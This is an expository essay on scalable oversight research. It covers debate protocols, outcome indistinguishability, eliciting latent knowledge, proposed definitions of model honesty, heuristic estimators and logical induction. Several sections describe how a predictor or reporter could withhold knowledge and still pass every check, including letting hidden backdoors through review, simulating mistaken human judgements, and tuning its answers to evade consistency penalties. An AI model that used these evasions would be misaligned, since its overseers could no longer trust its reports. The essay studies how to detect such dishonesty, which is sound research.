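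The general rule uses the sensitivity $s$, known in complexity theory as fractional block sensitivity. Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that every set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and $s$ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If the second debater picks subclaims in proportion to the weights that give this smallest sum, the chance of picking a false answer is at least $1/s$ in every round. After $d$ rounds, a lie about the original claim reaches the judge with probability at least $1/s^d$.

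With $s = 4$ and five rounds, each run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie. About 2,400 repetitions raise that chance to 90%, whereas checking every branch would require asking the judge $99^5$, or about 9.5 billion, questions.

The second debater does not need to know which answers are false, only how the conclusion depends on them. The guarantee also holds for every individual question, while that of prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, so neither has to find a best response to a particular opponent. Li and colleagues state that the protocol covers the same class of stable problems as prover-estimator debate, so for these problems a judge can discourage obfuscation without indistinguishable probabilities.

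The new protocol does not help with fragile arguments. For the ten intervals, $s$ is 10 in every round, so random picks find the false subclaim no more often than guessing did. Li and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable if the only way to learn about human judgements is to ask for them one at a time. If every split has a sensitivity of at least $s$, a checker that asks the judge $m$ questions can distinguish the true situation from some false one with an advantage of at most $m/s^d$. In the example with $s = 4$ and five rounds, the checker needs at least 819 questions to be right 90% of the time.

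The Miller–Rabin test shows how much can depend on that restriction. It can establish that $N$ is composite without finding a factor, because it uses the arithmetic behind divisibility instead of trying possible divisors one by one. Li and colleagues doubt that anything similar is possible for human judgement, since it would seem to require reading the "code" behind a person's verdicts. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about those verdicts would help, or whether a protocol could use the second debater's ability to solve the same problems as the first.

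## What a predictor can hide while passing every check, and stronger definitions of honesty

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can pass without finding a hidden flaw because it doesn't know where the flaw is. A predictor can also pass while knowing more than it reports, because outcome indistinguishability tests its predictions only against what the checkers can compute.

### A bit that only the predictor can compute

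Suppose a developer gives a predictor the two secret primes behind $N$. For every case $x$ it can now compute a bit $b(x)$, which is 1 if $x$ is a square modulo $N$ and 0 if not, so the bit settles the outcome. The checkers don't have the primes and can't find them. Consider two versions of the predictor:

- P reports $b(x)$.
- Q computes $b(x)$, ignores it, and reports 1/2.

Both pass every checker that doesn't have the primes. In the example from Dwork and colleagues, 1/2 was the best feasible prediction. Q has a better one but doesn't output it, and the definition permits this.

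Checkers that see the predictions limit how a predictor can withhold what it knows. Suppose it hedges, reporting 0.75 when the bit is 1 and 0.25 when it is 0. A checker that accepts when the prediction is 0.75 and the outcome is "yes" accepts real outcomes with probability 0.5 and coin tosses weighted by the predictions with probability 0.375, an advantage of 0.125. The predictor also can't hide only one kind of answer. If it reported 1/2 for some of the squares and the truth for everything else, every case with a prediction of 1/2 would turn out "yes". To hide a "yes", it has to give the same number to enough cases that turn out "no".

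A predictor that passes every check can still cause harm. Suppose 1% of the proposed changes to a program contain a backdoor, a deliberately hidden way in, and the predictor can recognise these changes but no checker can. The predictor will pass if it gives every change a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, but a reviewer who rejects only changes with a probability above 5% will then let in every backdoor. The predictor would also pass if it reported 1 for the changes with a backdoor and 0 for the rest, and the same reviewer would then stop every backdoor.

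### Telling the two versions apart

P has a squared loss of 0 and Q has 0.25. If the developer trains on recorded outcomes, this difference strongly favours disclosure. Suppose a predictor reports $1/2 + t\,(b(x) - 1/2)$, which is Q at $t = 0$ and P at $t = 1$. It is off by $(1-t)/2$ in every case, so its squared loss is $(1-t)^2/4$. Even a slight disclosure, with $t$ just above 0, lowers the loss. Q already computes the bit, so only the last step of its computation has to change, and ordinary training would probably make that change. The repair loop would leave Q as it is, because it changes predictions only when a checker detects an error.

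A perfect predictor of fair coin tosses also has a loss of 0.25, so the judge needs something to compare Q with. If P is available for comparison, the judge can use a checker that queries P on the case and accepts when the outcome matches P's prediction. This checker accepts every real outcome and half of the coin tosses, which gives it an advantage of 1/2 against Q. None of the four access levels allows this, because their checkers can query only the predictor under test, and Q outputs 1/2 for every query.

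The judge can test the rival on fresh outcomes without trusting it or understanding how it works. A rival that was only guessing would match 20 outcomes in a row about once in a million attempts. Even a rival that is right only 60% of the time gives the judge a checker with an advantage of 0.1. A judge could therefore encourage disclosure by letting several predictors compete on squared loss.

Competition works only if some rival knows the bit and reports it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training processes may make AI systems' outputs more correlated than people's. Rivals with similar training might lack or withhold the same information.

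A judge with access to Q's code could also search it for the primes by testing whether each stretch of stored digits divides $N$. This would distinguish Q from a predictor that reports 1/2 because it doesn't have the primes, which comparing their predictions cannot do. But a developer could disguise the primes, and neural networks rarely store knowledge in such a recognisable form. Research such as *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) looks for patterns in a model's internal activity that indicate the truth even when its output is false. A small classifier called a probe translates these patterns into answers people can read.

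### When the recorded answer is a person's judgement

Squared loss favours P only because the records contain the real outcomes. If they contain only a person's answers, a predictor does best by predicting those answers, mistakes included, just as it does when it trains on a judge's verdicts. That predictor passes every checker at every access level, while one that reports the truth fails if a checker can recognise enough of the mistakes.

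*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, examines this problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the cameras will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences protect the diamond, but the video looks just as good after others that replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera.

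To predict the video correctly, the model must in some way represent the tampering. The developers therefore train a reporter, an added component that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on questions that people can answer with confidence, and hope that it also answers harder ones honestly. Two very different reporters could result:

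- The *direct translator* converts the model's understanding into human terms. When the model expects tampering, it reports that the diamond is gone.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video. It reports that the diamond is safe whenever the tampering would fool a person.

If people make no mistakes in the training cases, the two reporters give the same answers on those cases, and neither the loss nor any checker can tell them apart there. If people do make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better. For example, if 1% of the labels are wrong and the simulator predicts each of these mistakes, its average squared loss is 0, while the direct translator's is 0.01. The loss therefore penalises disclosure here, although it rewarded P for disclosing what it knew.

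Better-informed people could label more cases of tampering correctly, but not all of them. Someone who planned an act of tampering could label it, since they know what happened even if an observer would be fooled. AI assistants could also teach people to recognise more kinds of tampering. But Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out that a reporter could then simulate the best-informed person available. It would still miss tampering that exploits something nobody understands, such as some property of transistors.

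### Repairing the labels and testing for consistency

Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggest several ways to limit the damage from wrong labels:

- Penalise an answer only if a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative. The reporter then doesn't have to reproduce arbitrary features of human answers.
- Train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and let people abstain when they are no longer sure.
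- Use methods that learn from fewer examples. If 10,000 labels are enough, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable, whereas a billion labels without a mistake would require an error rate of about one in a billion.
- Look for labels with an unusually large influence on the reporter's behaviour, and recheck or discard them.

These measures help if training with entirely correct labels would favour the direct translator. Ensuring this is the harder part of the problem, and the 2021 report does not solve it.

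One idea is to look for patterns that arise only when a reporter reasons backwards from the video. Suppose a robber is trying to steal the diamond, and some innocuous-looking step in a plan often leads to tampering. When a plan contains this step, the model assigns a probability of 49% to tampering and 1% to a successful defence, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People notice the step but don't know what it does, and they consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely.

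| Given this step | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both, if independent | Both, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| human simulator | 25% | 25% | 6% | almost never |

The human simulator attributes half of the safe-looking videos to each explanation. It almost never reports both, because one is enough to explain the video. Its answers therefore have a strong negative correlation that the direct translator's don't, and the developers could penalise this correlation. But a reporter could start from the human simulator's answers, find the correlations the developers penalise, and adjust its answers to remove them. This might take less computation than translating the model's knowledge.

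The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a similar problem with rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A reporter can use the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider compatible with the video. Its answers vary, but they contain no more information about the diamond.

### Allowing for human errors in unknown places

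Debate also relies on human judgement, because a person decides the last step. AISI's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes to assume only that the person is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which. In a debate where Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it, the rules would change as follows:

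1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable.
2. The rule may mark at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions in some agreed distribution.
3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the person, Bob may replace the answer with any other.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any such fraction of the questions. According to the post, the outcome is less certain when the debaters' computing power is limited.

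Bob's rule covers every possible question, so he can't write it out. The post suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it about each question from that same saved state. The judge could sample questions to check that the copy doesn't mark too many. However, the copy would have to anticipate much of the debate before it began.

Choosing the distribution is harder. Suppose a person is wrong about 1% of the questions they normally encounter. The debaters could steer towards strange questions that make up less than 1% of the normal ones, and the person could be wrong about all of them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts something similar when AI systems do research, because optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The judge could instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters ask, but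 that requires knowing how often people get those questions right, and many of them have no known answers.

A commenter on the post raised a further problem, using the example of claims about whether a particular computer program ever halts. If the agreed distribution covers all programs, the questions relevant to this one make up a tiny fraction of it, so Bob can mark them all. Alice then loses even if the claim is true, unless she can prove it without help. The discussion includes two suggestions for setting $\varepsilon$. Teams of experts could estimate the error rate by spending more time on a sample of questions, or developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the debates stop being useful, then lower it slightly. The second approach sets the margin for human error by how much the debates can tolerate while staying useful, which may be less than safety requires.

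### Comparing a model with its own abilities

All the checkers so far have only the judge's abilities, which is why Q can hide its bit from them. AISI suggests a definition of honesty whose tests have the model's abilities instead. It hopes such a definition would let debate return a model's best guess on questions where no correct answer is within reach, and would require less stability and computation than a guarantee of correctness.

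Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of functions available to the players in prover-estimator debate, and let an $\mathcal{A}$-circuit be a circuit that can call these functions. Write $M(x)$ for the model's run on question $x$. AISI's first guess at a definition requires that

$$\Pr[\,C \text{ correctly labels the run } M(x) \text{ as right or wrong}\,] \le \text{chance} + O(\varepsilon)$$

for every small $\mathcal{A}$-circuit $C$.

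Suppose Q has to answer "yes" or "no" and, true to its prediction of 1/2, tosses a coin. Half of its answers are right. Since Q can compute $b(x)$, that function belongs in $\mathcal{A}$, and a small circuit can compare each answer with the bit and label every run correctly. Q therefore fails. If a model doesn't have the primes and nothing in $\mathcal{A}$ can compute the bit, it passes with the same coin tosses. The definition thus distinguishes ignorance from withholding, which outcome indistinguishability can't do. (The circuit has to see the model's answer. AISI's wording gives it only the question, and no circuit can predict a fresh coin toss from that.)

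It isn't clear what "chance" means when most runs are right. If it means 1/2, a circuit that labels every run "right" beats chance whenever the model is right noticeably more than half the time, so even P fails. Chance could instead mean the success rate of giving every run the same label, whichever label is correct more often. Then P passes, but so does a model that computes the bit and always gives the opposite answer, because labelling all of its runs "wrong" is correct every time and no circuit can do better.

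The second reading can also miss clusters of errors. Suppose a model is right on 90% of its runs, and a circuit can pick out a group containing 5% of the runs, of which 45% are wrong. Runs in this group are 4.5 times as likely to be wrong as the average run. But 55% of them are right, so labelling them all "wrong" can't beat the 90% accuracy of labelling every run "right".

An alternative that AISI does not propose would compare answers instead of labels. It would require that no small $\mathcal{A}$-circuit answer the questions correctly noticeably more often than the model does.

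| Requirement | P | Q, tossing a coin | model that always gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| no circuit labels runs better than 1/2 | fails | fails | fails |
| no circuit labels runs better than the best constant label | passes | fails | passes |
| no circuit answers better than the model | passes | fails | fails |

For a model that reports probabilities, the natural version is that no small $\mathcal{A}$-circuit can achieve a noticeably lower squared loss. This would also catch the cluster of errors if the model reports 90% confidence in every answer, since a circuit could lower the confidence to 55% in the runs it picks out. But that would reduce the loss by only $0.05 \times 0.35^2 \approx 0.006$, so the tolerance would have to be small.

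All these versions require the judge to know what belongs in $\mathcal{A}$. Nobody has a complete list of what a large language model can compute, and a system that withholds answers might also conceal that it can find them. Testing whether a model meets the definition also requires questions with known answers, which are scarce in the situations debate is meant for.

### Estimates that cannot predict their own errors

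Another approach looks for dishonesty by checking whether an estimator's answers are consistent with one another. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a hypothetical algorithm $\mathbb{G}$ that takes a mathematical expression $Y$ and a set of arguments $\Pi$ and returns an estimate $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$. The arguments may be proofs, partial calculations or less rigorous considerations.

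In one example, $Y$ is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. Without any proofs, each digit is estimated at 4.5, the average of the digits 0 through 9, so the estimate of $Y$ is $20 \times 4.5 = 90$. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is the exact value, 78.

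Their guiding principle is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it expected a new argument to raise its estimate, it should have raised the estimate already. They express this in two formulas. The first, *iterated estimation*, applies whenever $\Pi'$ is part of $\Pi$:

$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \,\big|\, \Pi'\big) = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi').$$

In the example, an estimator without any proofs should expect its estimate after the first proof to be 90, even though it turns out to be 90.5. The other formula, *error orthogonality*, involves a second quantity $X$ and applies whenever $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ are parts of $\Pi$:

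$$\mathbb{G}\big((Y - \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)) \cdot \mathbb{G}(X \mid \Pi_1) \,\big|\, \Pi_2\big) = 0.$$

Roughly, the estimator should estimate that its error on $Y$ is uncorrelated with any estimate of $X$ it could make from the arguments it already has.

To apply this to P and Q, let $Y$ be the bit $b(x)$, and let $F$ be an argument that gives the primes and uses them to compute the bit. An estimator that behaves like P outputs 1/2 without $F$ and the correct bit when given $F$, which is compatible with both formulas. An estimator that behaves like Q ignores $F$ and always outputs 1/2. This is also compatible with both formulas, because it predicts that its estimate will not change and that its errors have no pattern.

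Error orthogonality does rule out revealing the bit under one description while withholding it under another. Suppose that $X$ is the same bit as $Y$, described in different words, and that the estimator, given $F$, reports the correct bit for $X$ but 1/2 for $Y$. The product in the formula is then $(Y - 1/2)\cdot Y$, which is 1/2 when the bit is 1 and 0 when it is 0. An estimator that is given $X = Y$ but not $F$ should estimate this product as 1/4, but error orthogonality requires 0.

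A third property, respect for proofs, rules out ignoring $F$ altogether. If the arguments contain a proof that $Y$ is at least 1, the estimate must be at least 1. But this constrains only how the estimator uses the arguments it receives, so if whoever supplies them leaves out $F$, the estimator can answer 1/2 without violating any of these requirements.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues identify two problems with their formulas. An estimator might satisfy iterated estimation "by fiat", recognising questions about its own later estimates and returning its current one. The formulas also involve the estimator's estimates of its own output, so they don't easily determine how it should answer even simple questions.

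To avoid this, they replace the outer estimate with an average over a distribution of expressions:

$$\mathbb{E}_Y\big[(Y - \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi))\,X\big] = 0.$$

This is multiaccuracy, with $X$ in the role of a checker's $D(x)$. If $X$ is the estimate itself, the formula becomes the condition that degree-2 multicalibration adds to multiaccuracy, applied to the whole population. The formula no longer refers to itself, but it also no longer tests what information the estimator has. P satisfies it, and Q satisfies it up to a small tolerance, for every $X$ that someone can compute efficiently without the primes.

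Even this version can be very hard to achieve. One of Christiano, Hilton and colleagues' test problems is to estimate the average product of many correlated, normally distributed quantities. Suppose we have two partial estimates and want a weighted sum of them whose error is uncorrelated with both. Computing the correlation needed for the weights is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. They conjecture that more complicated combinations don't avoid the difficulty.

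Their other test problem is the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products like the determinant but without the minus signs. They found an estimator that satisfied the accuracy condition for three simple predictors, but it sometimes gave negative estimates for matrices with only positive entries. They concluded that this approach is unlikely to succeed, and left open how to formalise the principle of unpredictable errors.

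### Prices that no trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses traders to test a reasoner's probabilities. Every day, the reasoner assigns each mathematical sentence a price between 0 and 1, which serves as the reasoner's probability that the sentence is true. Traders can buy or sell shares at these prices, and a share pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A slow process publishes proofs. If the reasoner keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader can buy a share every day and gain 50 cents on each once the proof appears.

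Let $T_i$ be a trader's transactions on day $i$, including the cash paid or received, and let $D_n$ be the set of sentences proved by day $n$. A world $W$ assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, and $W(T_i)$ is the value of the transactions in that world. The trader exploits the reasoner if the set of values

$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ logically consistent with } D_n \Big\}$$

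has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a bounded amount and gains without bound. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits it whose strategy for day $n$ takes time polynomial in $n$ to compute.

A trader can profit even from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents each and ten of another at 30 cents each, for \$5 in total. Once someone proves that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares are together worth at least \$10.

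This criterion doesn't need a distribution of cases, and it requires the reasoner to learn patterns in claims before the claims are proved. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that if the prices ignored a pattern that an efficient method could identify, a trader could use the pattern to make money. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run. For large $n$, a logical inductor will by day $n$ give a probability near 1 to the claim that the program's $n$th output is 0, 1 or 2, however long the program would take to run. Where no pattern is available, the prices approach the frequency with which such claims are true. If the digits of $\pi$ are as hard to predict as they seem, "the $n$th digit is a 7" gets a probability of about 10% for large $n$.

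It isn't obvious that such prices exist, because prices and trades depend on each other. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, and traders could buy below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to respond continuously to prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Defensive forecasting uses the same idea to find a prediction at which the weighted sum of past errors is zero.

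To apply the criterion to P and Q, we need a new and longer $N$ every day, because an efficient trader could have the factors of any fixed $N$ built in. Traders can't profit when prices equal the correct bits, and traders who can't predict the bits can't reliably profit when prices are 1/2, so the criterion seems to permit both. Like error orthogonality, it penalizes inconsistency. If the reasoner sets the correct price for one wording of each question and 1/2 for another, a trader can profit by buying the cheaper shares and selling the more expensive ones. The reasoner avoids this loss if it withholds the bit under every wording.

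The guarantees are also very weak in the short run. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it uses computing power inefficiently and has poor bounds on how quickly its prices become reasonable. A reasoner could set absurd prices for the first trillion days and still be a logical inductor, since traders' profits from a finite period are finite. The criterion therefore doesn't protect a judge who relies on one important answer.

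It also assumes that the published proofs are correct. If a person's verdicts replaced the proofs, traders would make money by predicting the verdicts, and the prices would come to reflect the person's mistakes.
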